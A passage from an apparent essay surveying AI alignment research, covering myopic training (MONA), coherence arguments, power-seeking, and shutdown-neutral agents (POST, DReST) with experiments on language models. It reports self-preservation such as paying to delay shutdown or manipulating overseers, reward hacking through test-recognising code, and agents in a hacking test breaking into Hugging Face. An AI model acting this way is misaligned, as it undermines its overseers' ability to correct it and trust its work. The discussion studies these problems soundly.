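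In Go the rules define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward is only a rough measure of what people want, a baffling strategy with a high score could be brilliant or a hack, and people may not be able to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues therefore think MONA is worth using despite its drawbacks for systems far more capable than people, but they don't recommend it for today's systems, whose hacks developers can probably still detect and fix.

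In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain the method less formally. One reader objected that training might produce actions that look good to the overseer but don't get anything done. Shah doubted this for agents of modest ability. He argued that if an overseer carelessly approves of clicking "Menu" when the task is to book a table, they would notice the mistake at the next step and approve of going back. The agent would be inefficient but not useless. For agents that use computers, he would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which relaxes the rule against looking at consequences by only one step.

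The method does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, and the length penalty, rather than the method, removed the incentive to do this. Designers therefore have to choose steps that are small enough for people to judge and too small to do serious harm, but nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system.

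Even a perfectly trained agent may stumble into a multi-step hack if each step happens to look best at the time. Farquhar and colleagues think finding a hack by accident is much less dangerous than searching for one, which seems reasonable, but the difference is hard to state as a theorem. A shorter horizon also doesn't always mean less reward. They construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

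A system trained on short steps may still plan ahead. Richard Ngo raised this concern in his 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*, and Farquhar and colleagues accept it. A language model learns from human writing before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have learned to plan as people do. The trained system might have goals that differ from its reward, think about them within a single step, and choose an action that commits it to pursuing them later. For example, it could leave a note in a file that it will read at the next step. MONA gives it no incentive to write the note, but the approval signal will discourage the note only if the overseer sees something wrong with its contents.

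## Whether training and competition produce goal-directed systems anyway, from 2021

Short-sighted training usually earns less reward, so developers will use it only if they value its safety more than the lost performance. Most alternatives to maximisers face the same problem. Even if no theorem requires an intelligent machine to have goals, people may build goal-directed machines because they work better, or training may produce them by accident. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* left this possibility open, since it argued only that intelligence alone doesn't imply goals.

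### Repairing inconsistent preferences

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepted Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function. But she thought coherence arguments could still matter even if they rule out no behaviour, as long as they make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others.

Her argument depends on what happens inside the agent. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to stay there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars stay still for now, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their disagreement. Similarly, an observer may be able to describe an agent's behaviour as coherent while its actual preferences conflict, and the conflict gives it a reason to change.

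One of Grace's examples is an assistant that arranges a gym membership for its user. It offers $5 a week, agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the classes. The assistant may have wanted this sequence of deals, but suppose instead that it wants the user to have a good membership and plenty of money, and weighs the two inconsistently. It treated the classes as worth at least $2 a week when it upgraded, but treated all morning use of the gym, including the classes, as worth no more than $1 when it took the discount.

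The assistant can fix this by choosing one value for the classes. If it values them at $3, it upgrades and refuses the discount, so the user pays $7 and gets the classes. If it values them at 50 cents, it refuses the upgrade and the user pays $5. No single value leads to the user paying $6 for evenings alone. The assistant prefers money to nothing, so it has a reason to make this fix, provided it can notice the problem and change itself.

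If the assistant were instead a program that read the same three answers from a list, it would have no preference for a lower bill, so the wasted dollar would give it no reason to change. The same is true of Shah's twitching robot. But the user does prefer a lower bill and will probably replace the program. Grace recognises this as a similar pressure from outside. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together could have done better. But this pressure fits the machine to its owner's preferences, which it could do without giving the machine any goals of its own.

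Grace expects an agent that becomes coherent to resemble its earlier self. If it was indifferent to trading anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It will also waste less effort. An agent that spends 60 hours a week expanding a business and 40 hours undoing the expansion makes 20 hours' worth of net progress. If it resolves the conflict in favour of expansion, it makes 100 hours' worth, five times as much with the same abilities. Grace therefore thinks that coherence makes agents more goal-directed and at least slightly more dangerous.

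A commenter on Shah's essay went further, suggesting that if part of a system is goal-directed, that part will tend to purge everything else. Another replied that proving this would require some assumption about the rest of the system. This matters for corrigibility because a system might want to finish its work but also be disposed to stop when told. It could resolve the conflict by weakening the disposition to stop, or by wanting to finish only work that nobody has told it to stop. Grace's argument gives no reason to expect one over the other, since the result depends on how the system detects and settles conflicts.

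She also doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. People still choose inconsistently between Allais's gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, although she notes that engineers sometimes achieve quickly what evolution achieved slowly or not at all. A reader of her essay pointed out that an agent that keeps losing money on one kind of trade might find it easier to stop making that trade and leave its other preferences as they are. AI Impacts' summary concludes only that there is some pressure towards coherence, provided the agent is minimally goal-directed to begin with.

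### Weak goals and strong goals

In the comments on Grace's essay, Shah replied that she had misunderstood which claim he was disputing. He thought the coherence argument worked if an agent cares about things and we expect those things to be fairly simple. He had denied only that a superintelligent system must care about anything.

Grace then suggested distinguishing weak goals from strong ones. A system has weak goals if it has some drive towards something at least some of the time, and strong goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She and Shah agreed that coherence gives a system with weak goals a reason to develop strong ones. They also agreed that this force probably doesn't act on a system with no goals, and that nobody knew how strongly it acts on systems that have them. Shah was less confident in the step from intelligence to weak goals than in the step from weak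 goals to strong ones. He thought it at best questionable whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything.

Some of the disagreement came from the word "imply". Shah's title originally said that coherence arguments do not "imply" goal-directed behaviour, and in ordinary speech "imply" can mean "make likely". Rob Bensinger suggested "entail", which the title now uses.

Richard Ngo's more basic objection was that nobody had explained what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser. Grace appeals to preferences inside the agent, but she defines a preference by whether it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes, which is a definition by behaviour again. Ngo compared expected utility with the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points within the game, and real people do die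 if they suffer too much damage, but it doesn't follow that real people have health points.

Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a theorem showing that doctors should use health points to decide whom to treat first would be a great advance, even if it didn't define damage. Ngo agreed that such a system could help doctors set priorities, but he thought it would mislead anyone designing an artificial liver, who needs to know about cells and metabolic pathways. He thought utilities would mislead AI designers in a similar way, because understanding goals requires understanding the concepts, instincts and desires that produce them.

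Ngo's objection limits what we can learn from examples like the gym assistant, whose preferences we stipulated. We can't determine a trained network's preferences so easily. The pressure that Grace describes may well be real, but without a better account of goals, developers can't use it to predict which systems will change or what they will change into.

### Training on outcomes

In a 2026 comment under Shah's essay, Yudkowsky argued that training can remove an agent's inconsistencies even if the agent never notices them. In almost any reinforcement-learning environment that grades later outcomes, strategies that go round in circles will get worse grades. He thinks evolution did the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave in daily life as if they had ranked desires. A machine could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but he expects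 training to remove it.

The fruit trader from the money pump shows how this would happen. Suppose developers grade the agent on how many cents it has left. In half its runs it goes round the circle once and ends with 97 cents, and in the other half it refuses to trade and ends with 100. The average is 98.5, so refusing scores 1.5 above it and circling scores 1.5 below. A common kind of training algorithm makes behaviour that scores above average more likely and behaviour that scores below average less likely. After enough rounds of training the agent rarely circles, even if it never understands that anyone was exploiting it.

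The result depends on how the developers grade the agent, however. If they gave one point for each swap, circling would score 3 and refusing would score 0, so the same algorithm would train the agent to circle until it ran out of money. Yudkowsky's argument works because people usually grade AI on results they want, and going in circles rarely produces them.

Another commenter agreed that this is a good reason to expect an AI to care about outcomes, but replied that it is a separate premise that doesn't follow from the coherence theorems. The commenter shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism and strongly expects powerful future systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thinks safety researchers have an important opportunity because no theorem guarantees this.

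The two sides also disagreed about whether the prediction about training counts as a coherence argument. An example helps separate the verbal dispute from the real one. A class of teenagers plays a pretend stock market, but none of them cares about finishing with the most pretend money. They want to make the share prices show funny numbers, such as 666. Anyone who wanted the money could make easy profits, but nobody bothers. A critic objected that the pranksters would soon run out of money, and traders with coherent strategies would then set the prices. Markets would therefore push towards coherence even if no participant wanted to be coherent.

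I find it useful to ask what removes the incoherent participants.

In the game, a limited supply of money pushes participants towards goal-directed behaviour, but only if some of them are trying to make a profit. In AI training, the pressure comes from the developers' grades. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong for systems trained on the results of long tasks, and much weaker for systems trained with MONA, which leaves later results out of the grade.

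Yudkowsky also cited a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring software worked. This fits the idea that training on results produces systems that pursue results persistently, even by unauthorised routes. It doesn't show that the agents had a stable goal that would outlast the test.

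Training may also produce a different goal from the one the developers graded. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on over 100 different sequences of one or more tasks, then observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that conspicuous features of the environment drove how the agents' behaviour generalised, and that goals learned early could persist and influence those learned later.

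If large models behave similarly, the order of training matters. If developers first train a system to get results and only later train it to accept correction, the earlier goal may survive. Corrigibility might persist in the same way if developers teach it first, although later training on results could still distort it.

### Tools, agents and competition

Some writers hoped to avoid the problem by building tool AI, which gives people information and leaves them to act on it. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that agents will outcompete tools, for two reasons. A tool has to wait for a person to act on its advice. Agents should also become more intelligent, because a system that has learned to choose actions can choose which data to learn from, which calculations to run and which outside resources to consult.

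A system that takes a second to make each of 1,000 decisions, and acts on them itself, finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends a minute approving each one, the work takes about 17 hours. A company might accept this delay for a few large decisions, as Drexler expected, but not for thousands of small ones. Branwen's other reason doesn't require an agent with aims in the outside world, because a system could choose its own calculations skilfully and still only answer questions. But training it to choose them by their results brings back Yudkowsky's argument.

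Even a small advantage can make goal-directed systems dominant if people keep copying whatever works. Suppose 1 per cent of AI systems in use pursue results persistently and succeed at 60 per cent of their tasks, while the rest succeed at 50 per cent. If each type multiplies in proportion to its success rate, the ratio of persistent systems to others rises by a factor of 1.2 each generation. Persistent systems become the majority after 26 generations and make up about 99 per cent after 50. But if buyers also count unauthorised actions as failures, and this lowers the persistent systems' success rate to 50 per cent, their share stays at 1 per cent. Competition therefore favours goal-directed systems only to the extent that buyers don't notice, or don't mind, how those systems get their results.

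The reviewer who criticised Shah's essay thought that splitting planning between a machine and a person would make the system uncompetitive, whichever took the hard part. The reviewer also argued that if people understood a plan well enough to check it, they might as well let the machine carry it out. Shah agreed that people will want AI that finds actions with good long-term consequences. He thought it plausible, but not necessarily true, that such a system would also need to act on its own. A person who stays involved can stop when the plan starts to go wrong, an advantage the reviewer's argument leaves out.

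The reviewer also considered whether systems that learn to plan by imitating people could solve the remaining safety problems before a dangerous rival AI gained a decisive advantage. Solving them would take imitation that was both long and faster than real time. Imitators would arrive too late if the rival needed no more ability than it takes to imitate a person briefly. If the rival needed enough ability for long, fast imitation, imitators could do the work in time. Even then, the reviewer expected a goal-directed rival to win if someone released it before a defence was ready, because it would use computing power more efficiently and take more risks.

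Short horizons could be a disadvantage in trade as well as in conflict. One commenter on Shah's essay imagined a long-sighted system offering people whatever they want for now in exchange for everything after 2200. The offer would look generous to someone who discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, because they value a pound in 2200 at little more than half a penny today. The commenter thought that people care about the distant future but are bad at acting on it. The same bargain might tempt the owners of short-sighted AI, and the AI would have no reason from its training to object.

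These arguments about incentives don't establish how much independence people actually give their systems. Codex worked for seven hours from one prompt, which shows that customers can already delegate long tasks, but this example doesn't show how often they do so without checking the work.

### How much power-seeking would follow

Even if training and competition produce systems with goals, those systems might not seek much power. Tarsney analyses what a maximiser would do if we knew nothing about its goals.

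To see why the answer varies, suppose an agent must choose between two doors, and each outcome gets a random utility. If the first door leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3, and the second leads to those three and a fourth, then the second is at least as good whatever the agent wants, so we can say it gives the agent more power. But if the first door leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 and the second to outcomes 4 and 5, neither set of outcomes includes the other. The best outcome is behind the first door with probability 3/5. This is a weak basis for predicting the agent's choice, and the probability changes if we count two similar outcomes as one. Once we learn that the agent wants outcome 5, the second door is clearly better, though it leads to fewer outcomes.

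Trained systems don't get their goals at random, so developers will often know something like this. A reader of Grace's essay added that animals and people usually pursue several goals at once without maximising any of them. Obsession and addiction occur in intelligent animals but haven't come to dominate.

The risk of failure also discourages small grabs for power. Suppose an agent has a 99 per cent chance of completing a job with its own computers and 99.5 per cent if it takes over someone else's. If there is a 2 per cent chance that people will catch it and stop the job, taking the computers lowers its chance of success to about 97.5 per cent, so it does better to leave them alone. But if the agent could gain so much control that nobody could stop it, the risk would disappear and it would prefer 99.5 per cent to 99. This agrees with Tarsney's conclusion that the prediction is more reliable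 for agents with a real chance of near-total power.

The size of the goal matters too. If the agent wants to complete as many jobs as possible, and the extra computers would let it do twice as many, a 2 per cent chance of getting nothing won't deter it, because taking the computers still gives it an expected 1.96 times as many jobs. An agent with an open-ended goal may therefore seek power long before it could take over completely.

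Arepo (2026), who doesn't claim to be an expert, argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that writers have defined instrumental convergence too vaguely to yield meaningful predictions. Arepo also criticises its use to explain the Hugging Face attack. Tarsney's formal definitions partly fix the vagueness, but they often can't rank an agent's options by power, which supports Arepo's point about prediction. What the agents' training rewarded may explain the attack better than what an agent with an arbitrary goal would do.

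## Agents with incomplete preferences, from 2023

Grace's gym assistant had a reason to repair its preferences, because their inconsistency cost it money. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (February 2023) that an agent whose preferences merely have gaps may lose nothing, and so have no reason to fill them. While Bales's main objection to the step from unexploitable agents to utility maximisers concerned the continuity axiom, Thornley's concerns completeness, the axiom that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley later used gaps in preferences to design an agent that wouldn't resist shutdown.

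### The egg and the album

Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer one if it gains a dollar. Thornley contrasts this with a preferential gap, using the example of a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent might prefer neither, and still prefer neither when the egg comes with a dollar. No utility function can represent this gap, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with the dollar, and the agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

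A trader can try to exploit the gap in the agent's preferences. The agent starts with the egg and the dollar, and swaps them for the album because it doesn't prefer them to the album. It then swaps the album for the egg alone, for the same reason, and ends up with what it started with minus the dollar.

In the fruit trades, the agent preferred each swap to keeping what it had. Here it doesn't prefer either swap to keeping what it has, so it can adopt a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, it refuses to trade the album for the egg alone.

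Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its own preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent can take X now, or wait and choose between Y and Z. The rule conflicts with the agent's preferences only if it forbids Y, because Y is worse than X, while the agent prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Waiting could only lead to something worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken X.

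The case for the other axioms also relies on completeness. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends all four axioms with money pumps in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), but his pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky cited, assumes completeness and transitivity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation. Thornley chose his title because the money pumps are arguments with debatable assumptions about how an agent chooses, not theorems, and the actual theorems don't establish what people cite them for.

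Some readers thought Thornley was quibbling about words. One proposed the missing theorem, arguing that whenever the agent has no preference between two goods, someone can swap them in whichever direction completes the money pump. This assumes the agent won't object to any of the swaps, but an agent that follows Thornley's rule objects to the last one.

### Does the rule fill the gaps?

The later trades of an agent that follows the rule may look like those of an ordinary maximiser with complete preferences. After its first trade, our agent always keeps the album when offered the plain egg, just as if it preferred the album. Each time it turns down an option, the rule also excludes everything worse than that option, so the agent has fewer arbitrary choices left.

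The agent keeps some of its freedom, since it can still choose either the album or an egg with two dollars, because that egg is better than anything it has turned down. What it refuses also depends on its earlier choices. A copy that kept the egg and dollar at the start would have turned down the album instead, and would refuse a damaged album later. The two copies could end up with quite different habits, although they began with the same preferences.

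An agent following the rule also needs to look ahead. Suppose it holds the plain egg and can swap it for the album, and there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will then offer the egg with a dollar for the album. If it keeps the egg, it may miss a free dollar. One commenter counted this as a loss, because swapping turns out better if the second offer comes and no worse if it doesn't. The reply was that the agent should compare whole gambles. If it prefers an even chance of the album or the egg with the dollar over the plain egg, it will swap, and if it doesn't, it loses nothing by its own preferences when it keeps the egg. The two sides disagree about what counts as a loss, and an agent that judged itself by the commenter's standard would have some reason to settle on a fixed ranking.

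*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) relies on resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because an agent's preference between two options shouldn't depend on what has already happened. Thornley answers that engineers needn't care whether it is rational, as long as they can train a machine to do it.

Thornley also accepts that his own agents would have complete preferences once people put them to work. Accepting this seems to me the better answer to the objection, because safety depends on how the gaps in their preferences are filled. He wants them filled in a way that leaves the agent with no reason to use resources to change the time of its shutdown.

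### The shutdown theorem

Thornley's theorem, from *The shutdown problem*, concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thorstad lists six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
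- It is indifferent to shifts of probability between things it is indifferent between.
- It predicts what it would do later, and uses those predictions to choose now.
- It cares about what follows from tampering with the button, and not about the tampering itself.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 8 to carrying on and 5 to shutdown, and the chance of a press is 50 per cent if it does nothing, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. The expected utilities of these choices are 6.5, 7.7 and 5.3, so the agent tries to prevent the press.

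The agent is sure to leave the button alone only if it has no preference about whether the button is pressed. Thornley names completeness as a further condition of both his own result and the one in *Corrigibility* (2015). If an agent's preferences are complete, having no preference between two options means being exactly indifferent, and any small change destroys that indifference. Utility indifference was an attempt to preserve it with a correcting term. An agent with incomplete preferences can instead have a preferential gap, a lack of preference that needs no correcting term because it can persist even when either option is improved.

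Designers could instead drop the last assumption and train the agent to dislike resisting shutdown. Thornley expects this to be harder, because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by pleasing her.

### Preferences between lives of the same length

Thornley proposes agents with "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, from its start to its shutdown. For example, a paperclip-making agent with POST prefers an hour-long life with 10 paperclips to one with 9, and a two-hour life with 20 to one with 19. It has no preference between any hour-long life and any two-hour life, even if one contains a million paperclips and the other none.

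Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. He expects that choosing at random would not lead the agent to resist shutdown half the time, because outside a simple test world every action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, so the agent has to choose between gambles.

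He proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads the agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It behaves as if it were certain that nothing it does can affect the chance of shutdown at any moment. With invented numbers, the paperclip agent might face this choice:

| | Paperclips if shut down after 1 hour | Paperclips if shut down after 2 hours | Chance of lasting 2 hours | Expected paperclips |
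|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 |
| Block the button | 9 | 19 | 90% | 18 |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the button because doing so raises the expected number of paperclips from 15 to 18. Thornley's agent only compares outcomes with the same shutdown time. It leaves the button alone because blocking it would mean 9 paperclips instead of 10 if shutdown came early, and 19 instead of 20 if it came late. The agent has the same bad goal as the maximiser and would keep making paperclips until somebody stopped it, but it won't give up a paperclip to prevent shutdown.

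The protection depends on how much the agent loses by resisting shutdown. If it lost nothing by blocking the button, both rows would be 10 and 20, and the agent might or might not block it. The agent would take over a company's servers if that let it make more paperclips every hour, even if it also became harder to switch off, because it would make more paperclips however long it ran. It would also not use any resources to repair a broken shutdown button, although doing so was one of the 2015 requirements. Thornley says he is aiming only at shutdown, not at the rest of corrigibility.

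POST also doesn't rule out an agent building other agents that resist shutdown. One defender of the proposal conceded this in reply to a reader, but gave two reasons to worry less. First, the easiest agent to build is an exact copy, which would also lack a preference about shutdown. Second, an agent that won't give up anything to avoid an early shutdown won't give up anything to hide what it is building, so people would probably notice.

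### A reward for varying the length

Ordinary training may be more likely than money pumps to remove these gaps. Reinforcement learning often uses environments where the agent can always tell what state it is in, and in such environments at least one optimal policy always picks the same action in the same state. An agent trained to optimality may therefore reliably choose one length of life over another, which counts as a preference under Thornley's definition.

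Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, changed the reward to prevent this. They call it DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent goes through a series of runs in the same environment and can't tell them apart or remember what it did before. The environment contains coins, and in run i the reward for a coin of value c is

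λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is the number of times the agent has already chosen a life of this length in the series, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a life of this length. Dividing by m stops the agent from earning more for a long life just because it contains more coins.

Suppose that λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths of life, and the agent chose the long one in its first run. In the second run, choosing the long life multiplies its reward by 0.95 and choosing the short one multiplies it by 1.05. After ten long lives in a row, the multipliers are 0.59 and 1.69. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't remember which length it chose last, so its best option is to choose at random. Over 64 runs, an agent that collects every available coin earns a total reward of about 19 if it always chooses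 the long life and about 67 if it chooses each length with equal probability. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of more than one run, the best policy chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible in each.

The DReST experiments used very simple agents in nine gridworlds. In one, a run lasts four steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The agent can reach a coin worth 3 only in the longer run, and the best coin it can reach in the shorter run is worth 2. Agents trained in the ordinary way pressed the button almost every time and took the coin worth 3. Agents trained with DReST pressed it about half the time, and took the best coin they could reach in either case. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the other agents, although they also had to learn to vary the length of the run.

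Nobody will know m exactly in a complicated environment, so Thornley and colleagues also left it out and made one length of life worth more than the other. They measured randomness in bits, where an even choice between two lengths scores 1 and a fixed choice scores 0. The agents scored above 0.5 as long as neither length was worth more than ten times the other. A score of 0.5 means choosing one length about 89 per cent of the time. Lowering λ would let designers use a rougher estimate of m.

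The agents in these gridworlds never had to give anything up to change their chance of shutdown. Thornley and colleagues argued that an agent that chooses lengths at random probably wouldn't do so, because that would be like deciding to toss a coin and then paying to bias it, instead of simply picking the option you wanted. They admitted this was somewhat speculative.

### Neural networks and language models

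In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with neural networks and then tested whether language models would pay. They trained the networks in a large set of gridworlds and tested them in new ones. With two standard training algorithms, the networks scored 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness and collected 74 per cent of the coins available for the length they had chosen, 11 and 18 per cent more than ordinarily trained networks. The ordinary networks had done better in the training gridworlds, so the randomness may have stopped the DReST networks from memorising them.

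The small language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained on questions that each offered a good short life, a bad short life, a good long life and a bad long life. Before training, Qwen gave the long lives a probability of 99.5 per cent and Llama 78.9 per cent. After training on 2,048 questions, Qwen gave them 48.7 per cent and Llama 50.2 per cent on new kinds of task, and the models almost never chose a bad life.

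The more important test used 500 questions of a kind the models hadn't been trained on. In each, a model could leave the chance of shutdown unchanged or make a later shutdown more likely. The second option raised the expected score but lowered the score for every possible shutdown time, as in the paperclip table.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
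| Questions where influencing shutdown was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

This is encouraging because the training questions never involved paying to change the chance of shutdown. If DReST had only made the models more random, Llama's average would have risen towards 50 per cent instead of falling further below it.

But Thornley's ideal agent would never pay, and how close these models come to that depends on how the software picks their answers. If it always takes the most likely answer, the models almost never pay. If it draws answers at random according to their probabilities, as is common, Llama still pays in more than a fifth of cases. Given ten independent opportunities, Llama would have about a 92 per cent chance of paying at least once.

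Further questions tested whether the models had learned the right pattern. Qwen mostly had. It favoured influencing shutdown when this also improved the score at every length, and was close to indifferent when this did not lower the score. Llama avoided influencing shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length, so it had not learned the intended pattern, although its behaviour may seem safer. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model was given questions in which it could influence a human overseer to get a longer life. Training reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent.

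These were all written questions with labelled answers and stated scores, and none interrupted a model during a task. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) later did that with seven other models.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also leaves open whether POST is any easier to instil reliably than good values. If it isn't, POST won't work as a failsafe when good values fail. Thornley thinks it should be easier, because the condition is simple and developers can measure exactly how long a life lasted. Nobody has yet compared how well POST and good values persist in unfamiliar situations. The Llama results give some reason for caution, since the model learned a distorted version of even this simple condition.

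### Thorstad's two objections

Thorstad doubts that the shutdown theorems describe a likely danger and that the remedy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. An agent that cares about respecting an urgent request to stop also cares whether it tampers with the button after receiving such a request. This violates the last of the six assumptions, so the theorem doesn't apply to such an agent.

Thornley argued that an aversion to tampering would be hard to train. Thorstad answers that developers need to train it specially only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after people have emphatically told it to stop. Showing that an agent won't always do what we want is far from showing that it is willing to do this.

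Thorstad makes a similar complaint about a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023). They consider an agent in a situation it never met in training, where it can shut down or move to states that it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutting down, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for one of those other states will make a sufficiently patient agent stay on. With many such states, most reward functions that fit the training favour staying on. The argument requires that training is equally likely to produce any of these reward functions. Thorstad finds this implausible, since a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

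These objections concern how often agents would resist shutdown if nobody tried to prevent it, and don't show that POST would fail to prevent it. Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence, for cases where developers have failed both to give an agent good values and to make it averse to resisting. If such cases are rare, a burdensome third defence is harder to justify.

Thorstad's other objection is that agents trained with DReST collect less than they could. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short life or press a button for a longer one and collect 100. An ordinary agent gets 100. A DReST agent presses the button half the time and averages 50.5, yet it earns a perfect score for usefulness, because the score used in the experiments compares its coins only with the most it could have collected in the life it chose. With two possible lengths, it loses at most half of what it could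 have collected, but with ten it could lose about nine-tenths if only one length is worth much.

Cullen and colleagues had already acknowledged that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They avoided counting total coins because an agent that maximised the total would have to prefer longer lives, and so might resist shutdown. Thornley's account of deployment also answers part of the objection. Thorstad's example needs a button certain to lengthen the agent's life. If every lifespan remains possible whatever the agent does, the agent doesn't choose at random, and works as well as it can for however long it lasts.

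Such an agent still won't pay to last longer, even when its user would want it to. Imagine one that earns its user £100 a day and runs on a rented server. The rental ends tonight, and £1 would extend it by a month. For any given length of time the agent runs, paying leaves the user's balance £1 lower, so if the agent cared only about her balance, it would let the rental lapse and cost her about £3,000. She could renew it herself, so the loss may be small if someone is monitoring the agent. The loss would be larger for agents that work for months without supervision, which are also the ones people would find hardest to shut down. Thornley argues that agents of this kind can still be useful overall, but the experiments so far haven't measured how much performance they give up.

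## Predictors with no stake in the outcome, from 2025

Thornley's agents have no preference about when they shut down, but they still prefer some outcomes to others. A system that only makes predictions might need no preferences at all. It would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, and people would decide how to act on the estimate. Writers on AI risk use the word "oracle" for a system that only answers questions, and some have hoped that an oracle could offer superhuman understanding without acting in the world.

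An old worry about oracles is that their answers change the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to predict his team's World Cup results. He can predict a defeat and then play badly to make the prediction come true.

An oracle can have the same incentive even if its only goal is accuracy. Suppose a regulator will publish an oracle's forecast of how likely a bank is to fail this month. If the oracle forecasts 10 per cent, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 10 per cent. If it forecasts 99 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 99 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second makes the outcome more certain. If the oracle's penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the result, its expected penalty is 0.09 for the first forecast and about 0.01 for the second, so it has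 an incentive to give the forecast that makes the bank almost certain to fail.

In 2019, Steven Byrnes sketched an oracle that would avoid this by not modelling the effects of its own answers. It would forecast the bank's future as if its answer had no influence, so it couldn't choose an answer for its effects. But its forecast could be wrong once people had read it.

### The Scientist AI proposal

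Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build a predictor that he calls Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had set out the plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* and proposed three uses for the predictor: helping scientists, checking AI agents' actions before they happen, and helping to design more capable AI safely. Like Byrnes, they suggested asking it for forecasts about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect.

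Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turned part of the plan into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They think current training gives language models unintended goals in two ways. Models first learn to imitate people, who have goals such as staying alive, and then learn to produce answers people approve of. The new design removes both kinds of training. It is an attempt at what Shah suggested in 2019, a system whose safety comes from the way it reasons.

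### Who said it, and whether it is true

The design starts with the training data, where software would sort every record into one of two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular person or organisation said something at a particular time and place. For example, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, so it would be recorded as a statement that can be, such as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'"

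Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record only that the company said so. The Predictor has to use all the evidence to judge whether the product is safe.

With invented numbers, suppose the Predictor starts with a 70 per cent probability that the product is safe. The company would call a safe product safe 98 per cent of the time and an unsafe one safe 90 per cent of the time. Its statement is therefore weak evidence, and raises the probability only to about 72 per cent. Then an independent laboratory reports a fault that it would find in 5 per cent of safe products and 60 per cent of unsafe ones. The Predictor now gives very different answers to two similar queries:

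| Query | Probability |
|---|---|
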